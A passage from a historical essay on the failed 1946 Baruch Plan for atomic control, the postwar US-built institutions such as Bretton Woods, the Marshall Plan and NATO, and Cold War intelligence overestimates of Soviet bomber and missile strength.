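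The consultants wrongly assumed that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it would still produce power but would be useless in a bomb unless someone removed the additive, which they thought would take a large industrial effort. They relied on denaturing to decide which activities were safe enough for countries to keep. Other scientists and General Groves soon attacked the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe say it is not technically possible. Without denaturing, far more of the industry would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own or inspect much more of it.

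### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on the power to shape the plan. He presented his version on June 14. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a very different plan.

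| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | The Authority has the final say, but private firms keep a large role | Countries keep them |
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | Much the same | All countries ban the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage fixed by negotiation | The United States gives them up once controls and punishments are in force | The United States destroys them within three months |
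| Violations | Other countries get a warning and decide what to do | The treaty sets penalties in advance | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not settled | No veto to protect violators | The veto applies to all atomic matters |

Baruch's main addition was punishment. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and listed five offenses, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The Carnegie Endowment notes that automatic punishment went much further than anything Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. It also led Baruch to address the veto. Under the United Nations Charter, any of five great powers could block action by the Security Council, so one that broke the treaty could have vetoed its own punishment.

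Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight against the veto was pointless. They reasoned that if a great power built bombs in violation of the treaty, the only real penalty would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. This was a good argument about punishment, but Gromyko wanted the veto to cover the whole control system, and a government that could veto an inspection could prevent anyone from finding a violation. Baruch still seems to have misjudged the issue, because he stressed the veto so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

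The Acheson-Lilienthal report had already set out most of the order of steps for which Baruch is also often blamed. In it, Barnard and colleagues made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and the covering letter from Acheson's committee pointed out that the United States would not have to stop making bombs at the start. Barnard and colleagues treated timing as a separate question for diplomats. They wrote that it might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. Baruch made the order a condition. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge of how to produce them only when an adequate control system was in operation, with punishments for violations in place.

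### Who would go first

The Soviet Union would have had to accept a survey of its uranium while the United States kept its bombs and remained free to make more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman in July that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The United States was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up very little.

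The Soviets also had a military reason to refuse. American planners in those years did not know where the Soviet atomic factories were, and they might have found out from a survey. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would have had a list of targets and the only bombs. It could also have resumed production, while the Soviets would have had no way to make the locations secret again.

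Gromyko's order of steps put the risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, with little more than the Soviet government's word that no one was building any in secret. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet army was still in Europe. OSTI gives this as the reason the United States would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The American order of steps also had a disadvantage for the United States, because its delegates would have had to explain some secret science to make the plan understandable. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five.

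By 1948 the Soviet delegation was offering a compromise in which the ban and the controls would take effect at the same time. But the two sides would still have had to agree on how much inspectors could see. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both, because enough openness to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. In a secret paper of early 1946, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected to letting foreign inspectors into American plants, and warned that even an inspection system that was 99 percent effective would be no guarantee.

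Under the terms that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes, the Atomic Energy Commission, where the United States and its friends had a large majority, would decide when each stage was complete. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in reality. He had good grounds, since the commission's final vote that year was ten in favor and none against, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

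### The talks of 1946

In July, while the commission was meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini to see what they did to warships, and invited the Soviets to watch. The tests made Baruch's offer look less sincere, although they broke no promise, since he had offered to stop making bombs only at the end of the process. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process. By September, Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight (Wellerstein 2013, *Liminal 1946*).

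The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov. On October 12 Skobel'tsyn urged a more active policy because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification itself. At the end of the month Molotov told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. But on November 7 he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

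This was a real change in the Soviet proposal, but the cables give little sign that Stalin had changed his aims. Molotov raised the matter because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not addressing control, and Skobel'tsyn had also complained that the position looked weak. Holloway concludes that the two leaders followed the negotiations closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Meanwhile the Soviet bomb project continued, and its first experimental reactor started up on Christmas Day, less than a week before the commission voted.

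The vote endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals, but the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further. The commission kept debating into 1948 with no real prospect of agreement.

### Why the talks failed

Oppenheimer and others who had worked on the first report blamed Baruch's changes for the plan's failure. His demands on punishment and the veto gave the Soviets easy reasons to object, and a more flexible negotiator might have kept the talks going longer. But the Soviets also objected to foreign inspectors and to the United States keeping its bombs during the transition, both of which were in the plan before Baruch saw it. Wellerstein finds many of Baruch's changes astute, because later arms control efforts also ran into trouble over inspections and violations.

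The best-supported explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin had decided to build the bomb regardless. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and nothing in the published cables suggests that he considered stopping it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making a Soviet bomb. This is a late recollection of someone else's intentions, but it agrees with what Stalin did. Gromyko did not put all the responsibility on the Soviet side, adding that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

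Many American officials were also reluctant to give up the bomb. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that as long as any country had atomic weapons, the United States needed "the best, the biggest and the most". His only alternative was an enforceable agreement to outlaw them, which he does not seem to have thought possible. Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Groves forecast that the monopoly would last twenty years, and officials who believed him had little reason to bargain it away in the first year.

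The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave almost as long an estimate, fifteen to twenty years for a great power working without outside help and five to seven with it. But they also wrote that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time" and wanted the United States to take all possible action before other countries had atomic weapons. In the same paper they advised against hurrying progress and opposed any exchange of information on raw materials for the time being, although the consultants' plan, a few weeks later, would begin with raw materials. Their caution made it very hard to trade an advantage they knew would not last.

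Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without one or two of the obstacles. They point to the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, the structure of the bargain, and how American policy was made.

Secrecy did much to undermine the attempt at international control. Hardly anyone could begin thinking about how to control the bomb until the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that it existed. During the war Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought the Soviet Union could find enough good uranium to build a bomb fairly quickly, but security rules kept them from arguing the point with Groves, who later persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last. In February 1946 newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and public support for cooperation fell. Wellerstein says Groves leaked the story, while Zaidi and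 Dafoe say only that he may have.

Much of the support for international control was shallow or served other purposes. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in his own department and away from Congress. Other officials favored negotiations because the public did, and expected to blame the Soviets if the talks failed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration lost whatever hope it had in the middle of 1946, about when Baruch made his speech, and both governments then negotiated largely for propaganda. The United States benefited somewhat, since it had ten votes on its side and the Soviet Union looked obstructive.

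The policymaking was also muddled. Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized". Truman disliked Oppenheimer from their first private meeting and kept him at a distance. Truman gave the most important negotiation of the year to Baruch and soon regretted it. Baruch filled his team with friends who knew little about atomic energy. Scientists who might have tested the plan for weaknesses spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic law on atomic energy.

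These problems were real, but Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. Muddled policymaking helps explain why the American offer came late and relied on a technical fix that did not work, but Stalin would probably have refused a clearer offer too. They also warn that they had much less evidence about the Soviet side, where Stalin alone made the most important decision.

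### Whether a different offer could have worked

The best time for an earlier offer was before August 1945, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and Stalin had not yet ordered his crash program. Telling him about the project, as Bohr wanted, would have given away less than Roosevelt and Churchill feared, because Soviet spies had been reporting on it since 1943. It might have reduced his suspicion, and it would at least have tested him at little risk. But Bohr could offer only a reason to start talking, not a scheme for control. Stalin would have had to give up a weapon that no one had yet seen work, and Hiroshima would have given him good reason to change his mind.

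The United States could have made a more generous offer in 1946 by stopping bomb production when talks began, canceling the Bikini tests, or matching each Soviet disclosure with one of its own. It had only a handful of bombs, so a pause would have done little to weaken it immediately, though it might have revealed how few it had. Such an offer would have answered Pravda's main complaint and made a Soviet refusal more informative. It would still have required inspectors in the Soviet Union, and Stalin firmly opposed foreign missions there. The small concession of November 1946 suggests he could adjust his public position under pressure, but it stopped well short of admitting inspectors he could not block.

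Zaidi and Dafoe think international control would have required very different circumstances. Their examples include Stalin's death in late 1945, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, and a Soviet Union equal to the United States in both atomic and conventional weapons. They also mention force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic factories unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan.

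Some American scholars argued in 1946 that the monopoly could not secure lasting guarantees. In their view, other countries already had some protection because the United States was tired of war and not aggressive. Those countries would therefore gain little by accepting limits before they had bombs of their own, and a serious system of limits and inspections would have to wait until then. The scholars thought the monopoly was useful mainly as a "breathing spell" in which the United States could prepare and negotiate agreements for a world where several countries had the bomb.

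This argument fits the evidence better than the hope of an immediate trade, because neither side could offer the other an equal exchange in 1946. It also included something the United States could do after the vote, when more than two and a half years of the monopoly remained, but few people wanted to do it. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer had given up on the talks, and he went to Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw.

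## The institutions the United States built after 1945

The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for atomic control, but many other countries accepted American proposals on money, trade and defense. Between 1944 and 1949, American officials helped create the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). These institutions are the best-known attempt to turn a temporary lead into lasting rules, and all of them, or their direct successors, still exist.

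### The size of the lead

In 1945 the United States had an intact industrial economy, while its main allies and enemies had bombed cities and heavy debts. According to the historian Paul Kennedy in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, the United States held almost two-thirds of the world's gold reserves and half of its shipping. Countries that had to buy food and machinery abroad needed gold or dollars to pay for the goods and ships to carry them, so these holdings gave the United States a great deal of bargaining power.

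The United States' share of world output is harder to estimate. *US Militarization and GDP* (2013) quotes the political economist David McNally, who wrote that American-based manufacturing accounted for half of world output at the end of the war. His figure refers to manufacturing, not to the whole economy, which includes farming and services. The war had also pushed American production to a peak. *1946 & all that* (2010) notes that in Angus Maddison's data, American output fell by more than a fifth in 1946, while output in the rest of the world hardly changed. Even if the United States had produced half of everything in 1945, a fall of a fifth would have left it with about 44 percent a year later. The figures for other countries are rough, because only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the war, according to Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003).

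The American economic lead shrank slowly. Lawrence (2018), in *U.S. versus The World (GDP)*, puts the US share of the world economy at 40 percent in 1960, 39 percent in 1970, 26 percent in 1980 and 24 percent in 2017. He attributes the change to growth elsewhere, not to American decline. US output, unadjusted for inflation, fell in only one year of that period, 2009.

### Accepting limits while ahead

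In *After Victory* (2000), the political scientist John Ikenberry sets out the most influential theory of what a country can do with such a lead. He argues that a state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power. It can then dominate other states, withdraw and leave them to their quarrels, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept.

A leading state has reason to build an order because its advantage will not last. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters about the book, Jervis, Nau and Schweller quote Ikenberry's remark that the leading state is "sitting on a declining power base". It may never again have so much to bargain with, so it gains by giving up some of its freedom now in return for rules that will still favor it when it is weaker.

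Weaker states may hesitate to accept the leading state's rules because they fear it will bully them or leave them to face their enemies alone. If they expect it to decline, they could also wait and get a better deal later. Ikenberry argues that the dangers of being bullied or abandoned are greatest when the gap in power is widest, so weaker states value a promise of restraint most at the start and accept the leader's rules to get it.

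Other states also have to believe the leader's promise, and an already dominant state faces the same commitment problem as a rising one. Ikenberry thinks institutions can help because they set procedures the leader has to follow in public. He thinks they work better among democracies, where foreign governments can watch the leader's debates and lobby its officials. As governments and businesses plan around the rules, an alternative order becomes harder to set up.

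He tests this on three settlements. In 1815 Britain proposed a general guarantee of security, but rulers like Tsar Alexander of Russia could not make commitments that others trusted. In 1919 a deal was within reach, and he blames its failure largely on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power. The 1945 settlement fits the theory best because the gap in power was wider and the main partners were democracies. But three cases are not many, and he developed the theory partly to explain the 1945 settlement.

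### Bretton Woods and the loan to Britain

In July 1944 delegates from the Allied countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a new monetary system. Countries would keep their exchange rates roughly fixed, and the IMF would lend to those that ran short of foreign currency. A government that accumulated dollars could exchange them for American gold. This limited the United States, which could not keep spending more abroad than it earned without eventually losing its gold. In return it expected a more open world economy in which to sell its goods.

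The terms reflected American strength. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who negotiated for Britain, wanted a very large overdraft for countries in difficulty, funded largely by the United States. Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, cites a 1941 paper in which Keynes reasoned that Britain could not ask for this help directly but might interest the Americans in "an ambitious plan of an international complexion". The Americans refused the overdraft. In March 1946 Keynes wrote a furious article urging Britain not to join the new institutions. Others talked him out of publishing it because Britain needed an American loan.

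Britain needed an American loan because it was close to bankruptcy. In August 1945 the United States ended Lend-Lease, the wartime program that had kept Britain supplied. That December the two governments agreed on a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 percent interest. The United States required Britain to make the pound convertible on July 15, 1947, one year after the agreement took effect, so that foreigners who earned pounds through trade could change them into dollars.

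Britain's finances were too weak for this. During the war it had run up large debts in pounds to its colonies and other countries. The amount of sterling in circulation had tripled since 1938, while British holdings of gold and dollars had halved. If the holders of those pounds all asked for dollars, Britain would run out. The agreement covered only current payments, such as those for imports. But *The Anglo-American Financial Agreement and the Crisis of Sterling Convertibility in 1947* finds that Britain also lost dollars through the capital account, as people moved wealth out of the country.

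Two weeks after convertibility began, Hugh Dalton, the British finance minister, told the House of Commons that the drain had not substantially changed. According to Hansard (1947), the record of parliamentary debates, he added that Britain had already let several countries transfer their pounds before July 15. The losses then grew, and Britain lost $175 million between August 10 and 15. In the five weeks of convertibility, it drew $600 million of the American loan and lost all of it.

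A secret memorandum by Knapp (1947), an official at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, describes the last days before Britain stopped converting pounds. Leading British ministers decided on the step on August 16, and the full cabinet agreed the next day. They planned to notify the United States without consulting it. On August 18 Sir Wilfrid Eady, who led a British delegation in Washington, told Treasury Secretary John Snyder that the run on the pound had left Britain no choice, even though the step appeared to break the loan agreement. Snyder persuaded London to wait a day or so while officials looked for a way to comply with the agreement.

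The Americans did not want to pay out more of the loan after a possible breach, but freezing it would amount to admitting that Britain had committed one. So they wanted Britain to stop drawing on it voluntarily. The British replied that this made no sense for them. Some American officials wanted to give way, fearing that Britain would otherwise repudiate the whole agreement. On the night of August 19 the Americans instead made a final offer. Britain could promise to draw only the sums it had already requested, and the two governments would publish an agreed exchange of letters. If Britain acted alone, it would get nothing more. London accepted, and on August 20 it restricted convertibility.

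The Americans still had enough leverage to stop Britain from drawing on the loan, but they could not make Britain's reserves last. Britain had been forced to accept the condition in 1945 because it was weak, and the same weakness left it unable to comply in 1947. The United States would have given up little by setting a later date, and might have ended up with a working agreement.

### The Marshall Plan

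No other major country tried to make its currency anything like fully convertible until the end of 1958. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* calls the British failure a major reason the United States bypassed both institutions and sent aid to Europe directly through the Marshall Plan. The dates support only part of this claim, because Secretary of State George Marshall had proposed the aid in June 1947, a month before the pound became convertible. The crisis may still have helped persuade Congress to pay for it.

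Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion in grants and loans, with the largest share going to Britain. It still wanted convertible currencies and freer trade, but now gave Europe years to adopt them. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations also accepted European trade barriers and currency controls aimed at American goods, even though these broke the IMF's rules. The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen credit Europe's postwar growth largely to the conditions that came with the aid, which pushed governments toward markets and away from controls.

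This policy fits Ikenberry's argument much better than the British loan does. The United States gave up money and sales early on and in return got partners that could later trade on roughly its terms. Helping them recover also shortened its economic lead.

### Trade and the North Atlantic Treaty

In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a temporary arrangement until a stronger International Trade Organization could take over. Congress never approved that organization, and the GATT remained in place until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Trachtenberg thinks that in its early years the GATT could hardly be called an institution, since it did little more than give governments a framework for negotiating. He cites the trade economist Douglas Irwin, who found that trade did not open especially quickly in the decade after 1947. In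 the 2002 letters, Robert Jervis gives the GATT more credit over a longer period. He thinks it prepared the way for the stronger WTO, because lower tariffs created more domestic support for trade and governments got used to a mild form of arbitration.

The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which created NATO, committed its twelve original members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ikenberry argues that the alliance reassured Europeans that the United States would neither abandon nor dominate them, and that they accepted American leadership in exchange.

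Trachtenberg agrees that NATO made it harder for the United States to abandon its allies, because a president could have withdrawn a promise to West Germany alone much more easily than one made jointly to a dozen countries, including Luxembourg and Iceland. But he does not think NATO restrained the United States. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, American officials planned with Britain and France through an organization separate from NATO. They were prepared to act alone if those two refused, and the United States kept its own military command in Europe so that it could. Europeans did sometimes block American plans, as in late 1950, when they resisted pressure for rapid West German rearmament. They succeeded because the United States needed their cooperation against the Soviet Union, and Trachtenberg sees no sign that NATO's rules mattered much.

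Trachtenberg also doubts that American leaders set out to build this kind of order. During the war President Roosevelt wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China to police the world together. All other countries would disarm, and the four would blockade or bomb any that threatened the peace. NATO came later, in response to the conflict with the Soviet Union. If he is right, the most important of these institutions came more from a new threat than from a plan to use the advantages of 1945.

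### What survived 1971

The strictest rule the United States had accepted was the obligation to exchange dollars for gold, which President Nixon ended in August 1971. The system had operated as its designers intended for less than thirteen years, because the main European currencies became convertible only in December 1958, and it was in trouble for most of that time. Foreign governments were accumulating dollars that they could exchange for American gold. *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network* describes how, from 1962, the Federal Reserve built a network of *swap lines*, through which it borrowed European currencies to buy back dollars before central banks could ask for gold. These purchases delayed the end of the gold obligation.

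Nixon's decision is strong evidence against the idea that rules can bind the most powerful member of a system. But the wider order survived, including the IMF, the World Bank and the GATT, and trade grew much faster relative to output than it had in the 1960s. Trachtenberg reports that world exports plus imports rose only from 22.45 percent of output in 1960 to 23.75 percent in 1969, but had reached 61.49 percent by 2008. He concludes that fixed exchange rates had held trade back, because governments short of reserves often restricted imports rather than devalue their currencies. Higher oil prices also raised the value of trade in the 1970s, so floating rates do not explain all of the increase.

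In 1971 the United States dropped the rule that constrained it most, its promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. Countries still kept their habits of cooperation and much of their open trade. The swap lines, which were supposed to protect US gold, also survived, and central banks used them again after the financial crisis of 2008.

### Whether rules or power held the order together

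Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, think Ikenberry gives institutions too much credit. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) doubts that bodies such as NATO and the WTO can effectively limit a dominant state. He argues that strong states can use an institution they control to bind weak states, but an institution they don't control has no means of binding strong ones. He thinks the allies went along with the United States because they shared its goals and trusted it not to attack them, so the institutions resulted from peace among these states rather than causing it.

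John Mearsheimer, another realist, emphasized the Soviet threat and predicted in 1990 that Europe would become less stable after the Cold War. If fear of the Soviet Union had held the allies together, they should have begun to cooperate less and arm against one another after it collapsed.

Ikenberry replies that after the Soviet collapse, the allies neither left the United States nor combined against it, although it led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had in three centuries. NATO continued, and later enlarged, even though its original purpose had disappeared. This answers Mearsheimer's prediction well, but it is weaker against Schweller, who would also expect allies that trusted the United States to stay. Henry Nau pointed out in the letters that Schweller's explanation is not really realist, since it depends on the values that democracies share.

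Jervis found Schweller more convincing on whether institutions can stop a great power from doing what it has decided to do. But Jervis argued that institutions can change what governments want and are able to do long before a decision comes up. His example is Germany, which has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO had earlier met many of its needs for security and status. Trachtenberg says instead that the United States made West Germany accept non-nuclear status in 1963, and that the allies deferred to the United States because they feared what it might do otherwise. Both explanations could be true, and the German case alone cannot settle how much NATO mattered.

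Schweller proposed a way to test Jervis's idea that institutions gradually shape what governments want. If Jervis is right, members should break the rules less often over time, even while the leading state declines. If they break the rules more often as it declines, its power had probably made them comply.

### The order in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the United States itself has done much of the damage to the postwar order. Nye (2025) lists tariff threats, votes at the United Nations that sided with Russia over Ukraine, and withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The United States has since left other United Nations bodies, and in 2025 it dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, according to *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026). Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, treats the tariffs and the strains in NATO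 as part of a single retreat from American dominance.

In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said the order's collapse was now more likely because the Trump administration was trying to dismantle it as well as give up leading it. But he called the institutions "very hard to kill". A president can hollow out NATO but cannot formally leave it without Congress's approval. Countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea want the institutions to survive for their own reasons. China also wants the trading system to continue because its growth depends on exports.

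The 1949 treaty has let any NATO member leave on a year's notice since 1969, and Congress did not restrict the president's power to withdraw the United States until 2023. That law is a stronger barrier to leaving than anything the founders wrote into the treaty, but it keeps the United States only formally in the alliance. It cannot make a president defend an ally, and much of what the allies gained from joining was confidence that he would.

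Experts disagree about how much of the order will survive. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* predicts overlapping regional orders with weakened global institutions at the center, rather than outright collapse. Philip Gordon, in CISAC's *Don’t Give Up on Global Order*, describes a growing consensus that the postwar order is dead, but argues that the United States can restore it. Nye thought the answer might not be clear until 2029.

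So far the organizations have outlasted American restraint. A later president could rejoin most of them fairly quickly, but Ikenberry expects trust to be harder to recover, because other governments have seen American voters return Trump to office and know that a president like him could win again.

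## The bomber gap, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability

The United States built its postwar institutions while it was clearly ahead of every other country. From the mid-1950s, though, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in intercontinental nuclear weapons. They feared a Soviet lead in bombers from 1955 to 1957 and in missiles from 1957 to 1961. In the late 1970s they began to fear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. Each time, American intelligence greatly overestimated Soviet strength, and the second overestimate hid a large American lead.

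### Bombers, 1955 to 1957

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, foreign observers counted the new Bison bombers, four-engine jets comparable to the American B-52, as they flew past the reviewing stand. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown past more than once in different formations, so there appeared to be at least 20. Those ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. Analysts allowed for aircraft that were out of service and concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 40.

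The forecasts were much further off. In March 1956, the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 propeller-driven heavy bombers called Bears, and that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the middle of 1959. They had little direct evidence of such a buildup. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and would build bombers because missiles would not be ready in time. They admitted that they could not estimate the future size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us", and warned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead.

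The Soviet Union did so by the late 1950s. It built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

In July 1956 U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, although the US Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100. In *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), CIA officials put the force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The forecast for that summer had been about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears. The forecast for 1960 fell from about 800 heavy bombers in the 1956 estimate to between 400 and 600 in the 1957 estimate, and to between 100 and 200 in the 1958 estimate. President Eisenhower's son John compared the last two estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* and noted that the armed services had disagreed about the 1957 figures. The air force said they covered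 bombers but not tankers, the army thought they were too high, and the navy accepted the low end.

The air force stood to gain most from the bomber gap, because it wanted more B-52s to catch up. The U-2 photographs gave the White House grounds to refuse, but it could not make them public. When the CIA began lowering its figures in November 1956, members of Congress who did not know about the U-2 suspected that someone had either inflated the old figures to help the air force or reduced the new ones to save money.

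### Missiles, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that countries had no defense against once it was in flight. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States, and this supposed shortfall became known as the missile gap. By 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961.

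They based these forecasts on a few test flights, rough guesses about how many missiles Soviet factories could make, and the word of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. He was bluffing, but that June two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in an internal paper, according to an essay by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of studies and documents on the missile gap.

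The table shows how many launch-ready ICBMs each agency expected the Soviet Union to have. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the later ones from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
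| 1960 | Air force | 200 | 700 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Army and navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961 | Air force, dissenting | About 50 | About 250 |
| September 1961 | The other agencies | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The services knew that these estimates would affect their shares of the defense budget. The air force, which operated the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest estimates, and the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The lowest were closest to the truth, but the army and navy had no better evidence than anyone else. They may have been right partly because low estimates served their interests.

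The missile gap also helped the Democrats attack Eisenhower's administration, and Senator John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. Historians still argue over whether he ignored the truth because the issue was useful. According to Military Wiki, the CIA's director briefed him on the differing estimates that July. But the briefing could not have shown him that there was no gap, since the CIA was forecasting 150 Soviet missiles within a year.

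American intelligence could not easily correct the mistake, because showing that there were hardly any missile bases meant photographing every place where one might be. The U-2s had photographed the test ranges but not most of the possible deployment areas, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and other diplomatic worries. In April 1960 a working group of analysts reported that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. This contradicted the official estimate, and the agencies set up a permanent group to search the rest of the country.

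The Corona spy satellites began returning usable pictures that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working missiles. In September the official estimate dropped to between 10 and 25 launchers, although analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas most likely to contain them. Even that estimate was probably too high, because the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM at only one operational base, according to Bird and Bird. The missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to wait for a better one.

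### The American lead during the Berlin crisis

Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961, and probably had been since 1959. The American Prospect (1994) puts the US arsenal at 185 ICBMs and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs around the time of the Berlin crisis. Soviet leaders seem to have understood their position. In February 1960 the CIA (1960) judged that they probably thought they could devastate American cities but could not prevent nuclear devastation of their own country.

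The United States therefore had a window of opportunity, although much of its public still believed the country was vulnerable. Its intelligence agencies could estimate when the window would begin to close. They did not expect the Soviet missile force to grow much until the second half of 1962, when a new missile would probably be ready.

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening to give East Germany control over access to West Berlin. On September 5 Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, sent General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative, a memorandum titled *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*. Kaysen (1961) objected that the existing war plan was essentially for answering a Soviet attack, with a response sized according to how much warning the United States received, whereas a war over Berlin might start differently. In a summary of the memorandum, Major William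 Smith described Kaysen's alternative as a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States.

According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kaysen wanted to give the president a choice that would kill fewer Soviet people and put fewer Americans at risk. He thought that if the United States spared Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare American ones. He also saw that the plan was risky and uncertain.

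One main problem was that nobody knew exactly how many missiles there were to hit. The day after Kaysen wrote, an intelligence memorandum, now published by the Office of the Historian, reported that estimates ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. The estimate later that month narrowed the range, but any launchers the United States had not located could survive a disarming attack. Soviet bombers and submarines could also reach the United States, and American analysts thought these made up most of the Soviet ability to attack it. Even if the United States had destroyed all of these weapons, the Soviet Union would still have had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Western Europe.

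According to the National Security Archive's description of Fred Kaplan's research, Kennedy knew about the first-strike plan but was more interested in ways to keep anyone from using nuclear weapons. His government could still use the American lead without attacking. Bird and Bird argue that the new estimate undermined Khrushchev's claims of superiority just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak. It also gave officials their first sound basis in more than seven years for deciding what weapons to buy.

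### How many silos would survive

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union did have a large missile force, and the debate had shifted to what that force could do. The United States kept 1,000 of its ICBMs, called Minutemen, in hardened underground silos. When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for every silo it wanted to destroy. In the 1970s both sides put several warheads on each missile and aimed them at separate targets. Some analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, those 210 missiles would carry about two warheads for every American silo.

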